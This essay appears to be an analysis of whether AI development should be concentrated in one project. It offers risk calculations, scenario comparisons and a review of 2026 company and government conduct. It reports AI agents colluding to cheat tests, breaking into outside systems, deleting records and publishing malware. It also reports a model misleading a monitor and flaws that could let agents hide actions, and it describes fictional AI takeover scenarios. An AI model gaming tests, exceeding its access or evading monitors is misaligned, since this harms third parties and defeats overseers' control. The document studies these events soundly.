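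In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Rendall and colleagues add that China doesn't yet seem to be racing to superintelligence, and that talk of a race could push it into one. But they expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make any agreement much harder to verify. They also describe the unilateralist's curse, the danger that when many developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious will decide the outcome for everyone.

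Sharing safety research might help even without an agreement. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think countries have a similar reason to share solutions to alignment, since none of them benefits if a rival loses control of superintelligence. The comparison is imperfect because an alignment method, unlike a lock that makes a warhead harder to misuse, could also give a dictator more obedient AI.

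## Changing the leader and keeping the argument

The argument about concentration in each of these documents assumes a particular leader. One can test how much the conclusion depends on that leader by substituting another, keeping the other premises, and checking whether the conclusion still follows.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, once made a similar argument about his own organisation. The AI Futures Project quotes an email, made public through the Musk–Altman lawsuit, in which he called it "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator", especially when another structure would avoid that possibility. His objection holds even if the person in charge does not want to become a dictator.

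### A break-even calculation

A new leader can change the risk of losing control of AI and the risk of a power grab at the same time, so it helps to combine the two. Let m be the chance of loss of control, and a the chance of a power grab if people keep control. The total chance of failure is then 1 − (1 − m)(1 − a). Write m₁ and a₁ for a single project, and mₛ and aₛ for several. The single project is safer overall when

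a₁ < 1 − (1 − mₛ)(1 − aₛ)/(1 − m₁)

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose that having several projects carries a 25 per cent chance of losing control and a 5 per cent chance of a power grab. The chance of avoiding both is 0.75 × 0.95, or about 71 per cent. A single project that cuts the chance of losing control to 10 per cent is safer if its chance of a power grab is below about 21 per cent. If the single project is less competent and cuts the chance of losing control only to 20 per cent, that limit falls to about 11 per cent.

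| Loss of control, several projects | Power grab, several projects | Loss of control, one project | One project is safer if its chance of a power grab is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% | 10% | 21% |
| 25% | 5% | 20% | 11% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% | Never safer |
| 10% | 5% | 4% | 11% |
| 60% | 5% | 24% | 50% |

Merging cuts the chance of losing control by the same proportion in the first row and the last two, but the limits are very different. Someone who thinks loss of control is likely can accept a much less trustworthy leader in exchange for that cut than someone who thinks it is unlikely.

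The limit also depends on how dangerous the separate companies are. The AI Futures team estimates a 2 to 20 per cent chance of a chief executive becoming dictator, which covers part of a. If aₛ took those values and the rest of the first row stayed the same, the limit would range from 18 to 33 per cent.

The formula leaves out at least three things. One is any difference in how bad the two failures are, since it treats them as equally bad. Someone who thinks a power grab is half as bad as losing control of AI would raise the limit in the first row from 21 to 37.5 per cent.

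It also leaves out how rivals would react. If merging the companies added a 10 per cent chance of a war that ruined everything else, the limit would fall from 21 to 12 per cent.

Finally, m and a may depend on each other. For example, a leader might be equally likely to be good, with both risks at 5 per cent, or bad, with both at 35 per cent. Each risk averages 20 per cent, so the formula gives a 36 per cent chance of failure. The correct figure is about 34 per cent, because the bad leader accounts for most of both risks. If the leader who is better at controlling AI is also more likely to abuse it, so that one risk is 5 per cent whenever the other is 35 per cent, the correct figure is 38 per cent.

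### A president who evades the courts

If Aschenbrenner is right about superintelligence, China and espionage, his security argument mostly holds even under a president who ignores court rulings he dislikes and fills the project with loyalists. Guards and background checks can still stop Chinese spies, though the project might become somewhat less secure if the president chose staff for loyalty over skill.

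The accountability argument fails with this president in charge. In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner says that leaving superintelligence to companies means betting on their chief executives "becoming benevolent dictators", but a government project under this president is the same kind of bet. Aschenbrenner also wants the project to shut down other people's dangerous superintelligence projects and to protect the country during "turbulent international (and national) power struggles". This president would be a party to the national struggles, and he could call a domestic rival's project dangerous to justify shutting it down.

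The security argument might still be enough if the risk of theft is very high. Aschenbrenner thinks a company's own safety precautions won't matter once its weights are stolen, because the outcome will depend on how careful the thieves are. This raises mₛ in the formula. If several companies had a 60 per cent chance of losing control and one guarded project had 30 per cent, the project would be safer even with a 45 per cent chance of a power grab. But if the government guarded the separate companies as well and cut their chance of losing control to 35 per cent, the project would be safer only if the chance of a power grab were below about 12 per cent. Under a president like this, it might well be higher.

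The bad president would be in office whether or not the companies merged, so a fair comparison includes him in both cases. If the companies stayed separate, he could pressure them, seize one or make a secret deal with a chief executive. If his presence raised the chance of a power grab with several guarded companies from 5 to 20 per cent, the limit for a merged project would go back up to about 26 per cent. He counts against the merger only to the extent that it makes a power grab easier for him. It probably would, because he would have one organisation to capture instead of five.

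Better procedures inside the project would help with only some of this. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends that a government project continually assess how hard alignment is, keep the option of abandoning rapid development, plan from the start for the world after AGI, and set strict requirements for reporting information upwards. These measures should make the project more competent, but they don't help anyone restrain the president if the reports go no higher than him.

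*liberty by design* addresses the problem more directly. It warns that new laws alone wouldn't restrain an executive branch with superintelligence, and proposes that legislators and judges use AI to extend their oversight, with people still in charge. This would help them discover what the president was doing, but stopping him would still require someone to enforce their decisions, and he already ignores the courts.

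### Worse members on the committee

The forecast of concentration in *AI 2027* would still largely hold if the committee members were worse people, because ambitious members would be at least as willing to take computing power from rivals. The hopeful ending would change, because it depends on the members holding back from seizing power.

How much it changes depends on how many of them a power grab requires. Suppose the committee has ten members, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of wanting to rule, the figure MacAskill and Hadshar use in their example. If a takeover needs six willing members, the chance of having enough is about 0.6 per cent. If one member can do it alone, the chance is 89 per cent. Now make the members worse, so that each has a 40 per cent chance. The chance of six rises to 17 per cent, and the chance of at least one is over 99 per cent. (The members wouldn't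 really be independent, especially if the president appointed half of them.)

A committee can tolerate quite a few bad members if it really needs a majority to act. But if a single member can bypass it, the committee is almost certain to contain somebody who might try. In the AI Futures Project's story about a secret takeover, the chief executive doesn't need any votes. Before the committee exists, he gets the access he needs from a few compliant employees by claiming to investigate insider threats. A version of the company's AI that never refuses requests and keeps no records does the technical work.

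Some other committee members later consider seizing power themselves, but the AI talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, fear of betrayal helps keep the members honest, but here it protects the member who has already seized power.

A power grab might not need to be secret. The AI Futures Project describes a chief executive who shapes the AI's governing document so that it does not fully settle who has the final say. The people who notice are either loyal to him or feel unable to intervene. The project's proposed defences include ensuring that no single person or AI understands the whole monitoring system and giving the chief executive only the access his work requires. These rules make it harder for one person to act alone, so the outcome would depend less on everyone's character.

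### A leading state that ignores its partners

If the United States ignored its partners in MacAskill's Intelsat-type consortium, the project would still have a large lead, and American officials could still use that lead to pause. But the project would lose most of its protection against dictatorship, and it would then resemble Aschenbrenner's project, except that it would have foreign investors.

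On these assumptions, the consortium is safer than several separate projects mainly because its partners can say no. MacAskill and Hadshar's figures for the chance of a power grab are 0.16 per cent if four leaders must cooperate and 20 per cent if one can ignore the rest. If the consortium also has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of AI, its total chance of failure is about 10 per cent with partners who can say no and 28 per cent without them. The second figure is almost the same as the 29 per cent for several separate projects in the first row of the table. If the consortium were less competent and had a 20 per cent chance of losing control, ignoring the partners would raise its total to 36 per cent, and the separate projects would be clearly safer.

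These figures exaggerate the danger because they assume that a president who wants autocracy will achieve it. They also assume that the partners stay after learning that their votes don't count. The partners might instead stop supplying chipmaking equipment or use their kill switches, and an American president who expected this might listen to them. The design passes the test only to the extent that these measures work without the president's consent. The voting shares help against a president who respects the treaty, but such a president is less dangerous anyway.

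### A slow laboratory with poor security

A failure of competence is a more revealing test for a CERN-type monopoly. Suppose the MAGIC consortium has honest leaders and its members' support, but its laboratory is slow and easy to steal from.

A slow laboratory does little damage by itself while the ban on other large training runs holds, and working slowly might even be safer. But members have given up their own advanced AI in return for the laboratory's benefits. If those benefits take too long, some members may leave or start training in secret, which could eventually weaken the ban.

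Poor security is much worse in a monopoly than among several closely matched companies, where a thief gets something that the victim's rivals nearly have already. A thief who robs the monopoly becomes one of only two holders of the most advanced AI, and the ban has stopped everyone else from developing anything to match it. The consortium's caution would not protect anyone from the stolen copy.

If theft raised the consortium's chance of ending in loss of control above about 29 per cent, the consortium would be less safe than several projects with the figures in the first row, even with no chance of a power grab. The members could vote to dismiss the director, but this wouldn't recover the stolen weights. The argument for a monopoly therefore fails under this leader, however well the members supervise him.

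The same bad management would do less harm at the European public laboratory that Petropoulos and colleagues propose, mainly because the world would depend on it less. If the laboratory were slow, its members would waste money while other developers carried on. If its models were stolen, they would probably be less capable than the leading ones.

### Replacing the leaders who leave AI with companies

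Plan A's argument for having many developers still holds quite well if a chief executive is bad, because the plan has training records published. Two bad governments would weaken the argument more, since they could overlook each other's abuses. Even then, having many developers would be better than a single American project, which a bad president could control more easily.

Bostrom takes no position on how many projects there should be, but his advice against nationalisation depends on the leader. If the government is trustworthy and the chief executive controls the founders' votes, a government promise never to take over the company would protect the less trustworthy of the two. If the government is more likely to abuse AI, the same promise is useful, provided that such a government would keep it.

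### One set of scenarios with ten endings

In these documents' scenarios, the leader's conduct usually changes along with several other things. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) provides a slightly cleaner comparison. It describes five futures that differ in how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is, and gives each one two endings. Both endings follow from the same events, so the differences between them show what the writers think decides the outcome.

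In "Arms race", leaders' choices decide which of two endings occurs. The United States secretly brings its three leading AI companies into a joint project with the government, known to only 200 trusted people, and China combines its own companies. AI is equally concentrated in both endings at the point where they diverge. In one, China invades Taiwan, largely automated forces retaliate within seconds, and the two countries strike each other's data centres. In the other, China blockades Taiwan and threatens nuclear escalation, the American president offers concessions, and both countries then accept outside monitors.

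The Centre for Future Generations says its team first assumed such a race would lead to acute conflict. The team added the more restrained ending after feedback that countries might avoid a direct fight. The two endings reflect different opinions about how leaders would behave and aren't evidence for either.

"Take-off" is almost the opposite. The leading American company, FrontierAI, races towards superintelligence. Employees who ask questions about safety get poor performance reviews or delays to their security clearance, and a whistleblower faces a smear campaign. In one ending, the AIs are mostly aligned, and people become rich and healthy while gradually losing influence. In the other, AIs assassinate dozens of leaders and eventually take over. FrontierAI is equally reckless in both, so the good outcome is due to luck.

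Having several developers doesn't save people in the bad ending of "Take-off" either. The developers' misaligned AIs have different goals, but they negotiate and build a joint successor. Diffusion helps only if the different AIs, or the people in charge of them, check each other instead of making a deal.

Much of the outcome in "Diplomacy" also depends on technical luck. In both endings, the United States and China first restrict the release of their most capable models. In one, researchers then learn to detect deception inside AI systems, which makes an international licensing treaty possible. In the other, they find that newer systems no longer reason in readable language. The governments don't cause that problem, but they make things worse by keeping the models from outside scientists.

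In "Plateau", the outcome depends on whether one enormous training run works. If it disappoints, cheap open models spread fairly harmlessly. If it succeeds, a rival company called OmniAI soon releases the weights of a similar model. OmniAI is fairly careful, but researchers remove the model's safeguards and criminals use it for automated hacking. The release does serious damage because OmniAI can't take back the weights.

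"Big AI" is the best evidence that concentration matters in its own right. Five American companies dominate the market in both endings, and in both at least one withdraws from Europe. In the better ending, described in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, only one company leaves, and Europe can resist pressure because it has a competitive developer of its own, NimbusAI. In the worse ending, American rules obstruct open models abroad, the five companies are rumoured to be dividing up the market, and Europe has no good substitute. When the remaining companies begin to pause their services, Europe struggles to keep essential digital systems running.

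The comparison isn't perfect, because the companies and the American president also behave worse in the second ending. But a company's threat to leave does much less harm when its customers can switch to another supplier. Those customers don't need to trust the leader as much, even if the leader is no better.

These endings can't be counted as evidence for or against concentration. The Centre for Future Generations assigns no probabilities to them and chose them partly for their usefulness to policymakers. Its team reduced 25 possible factors to nine yes-or-no questions, then discarded or grouped most of the 512 possible combinations of answers. It said it left out futures with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse because misuse was more relevant to policy, and that it didn't consider those futures unlikely. This selection may make diffusion look more dangerous than it is.

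One of the nine questions is whether there is a clear front-runner, meaning a company, government or consortium that is at least a year ahead. Because the definition covers all three, the scenarios don't separately test which of them should lead. The team included the question because a large lead could give the developer more time for alignment and make it easier for governments to intervene. The argument about time assumes that the leader would use it well, and the argument about intervention doesn't work if the front-runner is itself the government.

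## The record of AI companies

The fictional companies in these documents behave as their writers expect real ones to. OpenBrain hides what its AI can do, and FrontierAI punishes employees who ask about safety. By late 2026 there was enough evidence about real companies to check these expectations. Those companies had been more willing than OpenBrain to admit mistakes, but slow to notice that their AI had escaped their control. Hardly anyone outside a company, apart from governments, could make the company stop.

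### Who could overrule the chief executive

In November 2023, OpenAI's board had unusual power over its chief executive, Sam Altman, because a nonprofit controlled the company and its directors had no duty to maximise investors' returns. They dismissed Altman on 17 November, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him soon lost their seats.

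Aschenbrenner is right that the structure failed. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to replace Altman but couldn't keep him out. But they failed because the company depended on its staff, who threatened to quit and could in principle have used the same threat against Altman. If AI had been doing the staff's work, the threat would have had no force, and the outcome might have depended on whether the AI obeyed the board or the chief executive.

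In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. On paper it can still replace management, but the two boards began with almost the same members, including Altman, so the Foundation's directors would mostly be judging their own decisions.

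OpenAI also has two safety bodies. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November post, the company says that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions about whether a model is safe enough to advance, and that a committee of the Foundation's board may oversee those decisions. The committee can halt a release. The advisory group is weaker because the company's leaders can override it. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly comparison of AI developers, want OpenAI to remove the leaders' power to override the group.

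Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent. As far as is publicly known, the Trust has never had a confrontation with management like the one at OpenAI.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it intends to have as its AI improves. It dropped its pledge to pause development if those safeguards weren't adequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Nobody outside the company could hold it to the old pledge. Under earlier versions, the board approved changes after consulting the Trust. The trustees could influence the decision through the directors they had chosen, but couldn't veto it themselves.

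The revision fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader's margin of safety depends on its lead. It may also be a more honest description of what a company would do. But a policy like this offers the least protection in a close race, such as the one OpenBrain's committee faces when it votes on Agent-4 with a two-month lead.

By the Future of Life Institute's account, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers couldn't tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. They also criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, the kind of contract that might have silenced the whistleblower in *AI 2027*.

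### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. About 1,200 agents had been using an improvised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and some 700 of them joined the attack, all without OpenAI intending it.

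It had received several warnings. This chronology comes mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A security alert led staff to the message board again. The responders on duty advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- **5 July:** After heavy agent activity crashed an internal service, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They made repairs, and testing resumed on 7 July.
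- **11–13 July:** The agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.
- **19–20 July:** Another alert prompted an investigation, and OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.
- **21 July:** OpenAI told the public.

OpenAI disclosed its involvement a day after discovering it, but the discovery came about eight weeks after the first warning. The delay was a failure of competence, and largely of management, because employees had seen the evidence but the leaders responsible for responding hadn't grasped its significance. OpenAI also had software that monitored its models' reasoning, but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before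 the break-in. However, it had improved those monitors with hindsight from the incident, so they might do worse against something unfamiliar.

OpenAI's quick admission counts in its favour, though less so because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and other people were investigating it. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*.

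OpenAI engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its main findings and invited two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to study why the agents had behaved as they did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of computing credits from the company, according to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

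The investigators had good access but a narrow remit. Greenblatt explains in a summary that the investigation covered the agents' behaviour, almost entirely between 7 and 13 July, and left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own inquiry. The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication and didn't confirm its claims. The public therefore has independent evidence of what the agents did that week, but must rely mainly on OpenAI's account of why the warnings in May and June had no effect. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI didn't publish the instructions it had given the agents.

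### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. On 30 July it announced that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in three incidents. Its testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a partner's misconfigured test environment had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to that of its fictional target, and deleted records there. An unreleased research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped after identifying them as real.

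Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some of the relevant tests. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, and made it public in September. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of candour than OpenAI's, because nobody had publicly accused Anthropic of anything. But it reflects poorly on the company's competence, since Anthropic learned of these break-ins only after a competitor's bad news prompted it to look. This gives some support to Hadshar and Davidson's argument that rivals help to expose problems, since a merged project would have had no American rival's mistakes to learn from. However, two companies had made similar mistakes within months of each other, which also supports the worry that more developers means more chances for something to go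 wrong.

Anthropic also had to correct its account. In July it attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures and said Claude seemed to believe its targets were simulated. It later decided it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

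One of Anthropic's new monitoring systems made the same mistake in testing. It read Mythos 5's reasoning, accepted that the targets were simulated and raised no alarm. Anthropic found no sign that the model had tried to hide anything, so this is much milder than Agent-5's deception of the committee in *AI 2027*. Even so, the model had misled both Anthropic and the monitor, apparently without trying to. Other monitors did catch the behaviour, which is a good reason to use several.

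METR has agreed to investigate these incidents too, on broader terms than it had at OpenAI in July. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. Investigators may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with them. Britain's AI Security Institute had already found one problem independently, reporting on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in one of the institute's tests.

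### What the companies gave up to slow down

Both companies then accepted delays that OpenBrain refuses in the race ending. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

A second pause followed an incident on 20 September, described in Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). A model in training was trying to identify someone mentioned in a blog and used a gap in the network controls to question an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But an automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models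 for 11 days, until 1 October.

Noticing the problem took only minutes, a great improvement on the summer, but stopping it was still slow. Under rules OpenAI had described in August, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If this alert was in that category, the responders missed the deadline by about two hours.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that in internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. Withholding a finished product costs a company sales, so this is more convincing than a statement about values. On 18 November OpenAI still cited Astra as an example of a model it was holding back.

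Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the July incidents, and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes earlier, less publicised delays. In February it discarded three days of training on one model that had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found faults in more than a tenth of them. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

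Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions these staff transfers alongside the pauses that followed the incidents, but Anthropic says the effort began in early April. That timing makes the transfers stronger evidence, because the company took staff off other work before there was a scandal to respond to. The account is still Anthropic's own, published when the company badly needed to look careful.

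The companies paused even after weakening their promises to do so, so the promises were a poor guide to whether they would pause. But all these pauses lasted days or weeks, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume. Aschenbrenner wants a project that could delay for six months to check its alignment. Neither company has yet shown that it would delay that long while a close rival carried on.

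The companies' support for a coordinated slowdown has similar limits. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed a letter calling for one, and the company wants a lawful and verifiable arrangement "as soon as possible". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. But the Future of Life Institute observed in July that the leading companies endorsed a general pause only if well-resourced competitors in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time. None offered to pause first, and their proposals didn't specify what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it could end.

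### Inspectors by invitation

In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to having outside researchers work inside it as embedded evaluators. Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. OpenAI had already tried the idea between 21 July and 11 August, when METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine how the company monitored its own AI agents.

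In three weeks, METR's researchers found several flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions. They also estimated that only 75 to 94 per cent of the internal activity of OpenAI's stronger agents was eligible for monitoring, according to Channel NewsAsia's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. These findings support Kokotajlo's argument that outsiders can catch technical mistakes. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR hasn't verified this.

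The results of a pilot external review of OpenAI's AI monitoring system became public on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI received a 61-page report while everyone else got a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. The evaluators said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent. Companies have reason to be cautious, since an evaluator could pass secrets to a competitor, but these terms let the company control what the public learns.

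The table compares the people who might check a company's management, leaving governments aside.

| Who | What they can verify | What they can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Whatever falls within the agreed scope | Nothing |
| METR at Anthropic | The four incidents, with wide access to transcripts and staff | Nothing |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Internal safety evidence | Nothing, if the company's leaders override it |
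| Safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Internal safety evidence | It can halt a release |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | What the company and its directors share | It can elect most of the directors |
| Employees | Their own work and what colleagues tell them | Nothing formally, but they can threaten to leave |

Only people within an AI company's own structure have formal power to stop it, so the people most independent of the company have none. An evaluator who found something alarming could still embarrass the company by refusing to endorse its account. This threat is useful as long as the company needs customers and investors, as all AI companies currently do.

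### How the companies compare

For its July index, the Future of Life Institute assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. It collected public documents, press reports and answers to its own survey, which five of the companies completed. Seven independent experts then graded the areas they knew about, using absolute standards and weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades. These are the overall results, with the three areas most relevant to trusting a leader:

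| Company | Overall (score out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
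| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The grades measure what companies publish more than how well they control their AI. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the summer's incidents didn't affect the results. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of the breadth of its tests, and five weeks later OpenAI's agents escaped from one of those tests. The part of competence Aschenbrenner worries about most is how well companies protect their model weights, and the institute acknowledges that it can't judge this because companies rarely disclose it.

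A company that stays silent will score badly whether or not it is careful, partly because one of the 37 indicators is whether it took part in the institute's survey. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, which came last, objected that the framework doesn't suit its way of developing AI. A high score doesn't rule out failures either, since the two top-ranked companies have the best-documented failures of 2026. Lower-ranked companies may have had fewer incidents, or may not have looked for them.

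AI companies still differ enough in governance that the strength of an argument for or against leadership by "a private company" could depend heavily on which one leads. Anthropic gets a B, while xAI gets an F, and there is no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team.

### Good conduct while others can still object

In 2026 these companies still had to worry about employees, customers, courts and journalists, so they had selfish reasons to admit a break-in, invite inspectors and delay a dangerous product. Their good conduct is weak evidence of what a chief executive would do once superintelligence had made most of those people unnecessary.

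The failures count for more. The companies have learned from them, as the 15-minute alert in September shows, but their AI is also becoming more capable. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote out their plans in readable English, rarely seemed to want to deceive people, and had crashed one of OpenAI's own services a week before the break-in, yet OpenAI didn't realise they were responsible until Hugging Face announced the attack.

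## The record of governments and international bodies

In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and that some form of US government project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. In December 2026 much of Congress was worried, but there was no project. Yet the executive had already made one company it didn't own switch off its best models almost overnight, and had pressed another it didn't own into taking back its chief executive.

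### A worried capital with no project

Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes Aschenbrenner as saying that perhaps a few hundred people in the world realised what was coming. By November 2026 AI was an election issue. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Because the question covered both, some of those voters may have been thinking of local data centre construction. Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. President Trump calls the technology "almost completely good".

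The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the closest thing to a national project. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *The Manhattan Project for AI Is Finally Here* quotes the order's call for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Energy Department, national laboratories, universities and AI companies are meant to build a shared platform for scientific research. The companies stay separate and keep training their own models.

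Later steps were more modest. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine advanced models before release. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of commitments to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. A committee of each company's own directors would review the audits. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to another law firm's summary, Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

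In October he created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Despite its name, it won't be a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. The Force didn't discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. One member is building a system for companies to report breaches, and the Force has warned companies that it won't tolerate delays.

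The Justice Department followed on 5 November with its own task force to coordinate cases involving AI. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that, when the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before opening an investigation or bringing charges. This could make enforcement more consistent, but it could also give senior appointees early notice of a case against a company the president favours.

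None of these steps gives officials a vote on what a company trains, which OpenBrain's government partners get in *AI 2027*. Aschenbrenner's forecast could still come true, since *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* also reads him as expecting the state to absorb the leading companies by 2027 or 2028. But he expected a frightening demonstration to bring the government in, and the attack on Hugging Face in July was at least a mild one. The administration responded with the Accord, ten weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility. He could reply that the attack wasn't frightening enough, but he could say that about almost any event short of a disaster.

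### The order to suspend Claude Fable 5

Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government on 12 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required the company to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to ensure that it complied.

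The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the models' safeguards. According to a summary of the company's statement, ypyl's *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), Anthropic had reviewed the technique and thought that it was narrow, that it exposed only minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and that other public models had the same capabilities. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The most detailed explanation therefore comes from Anthropic, which objected to the order and was losing sales because of it.

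Anthropic had already fallen out with the government that year over its refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. The June order may have been a punishment for this, but the earlier dispute doesn't show that the security concern was a pretext, and the government's silence makes it hard for outsiders to judge.

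The refusal matters to the argument about leaders, whatever caused the order. Surveillance and weapons that need no soldiers are two of the things a would-be dictator would most want from AI, and a private company could refuse to provide them. In Aschenbrenner's merged project, the military would presumably have been asking people who already worked under its direction. But nobody elected Anthropic to decide what American forces may do. Congress could settle such questions by law, so that neither the company nor the president would make the final decision.

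The order showed officials acting quickly but clumsily. They had the models offline within about a day, which counts in their favor if the danger was real, but an order aimed at foreigners also cut off every American customer. The product line continued, and thezvi's newsletter *AI #197* lists a successor, Fable 5.2, among the models subscribers could use in early December.

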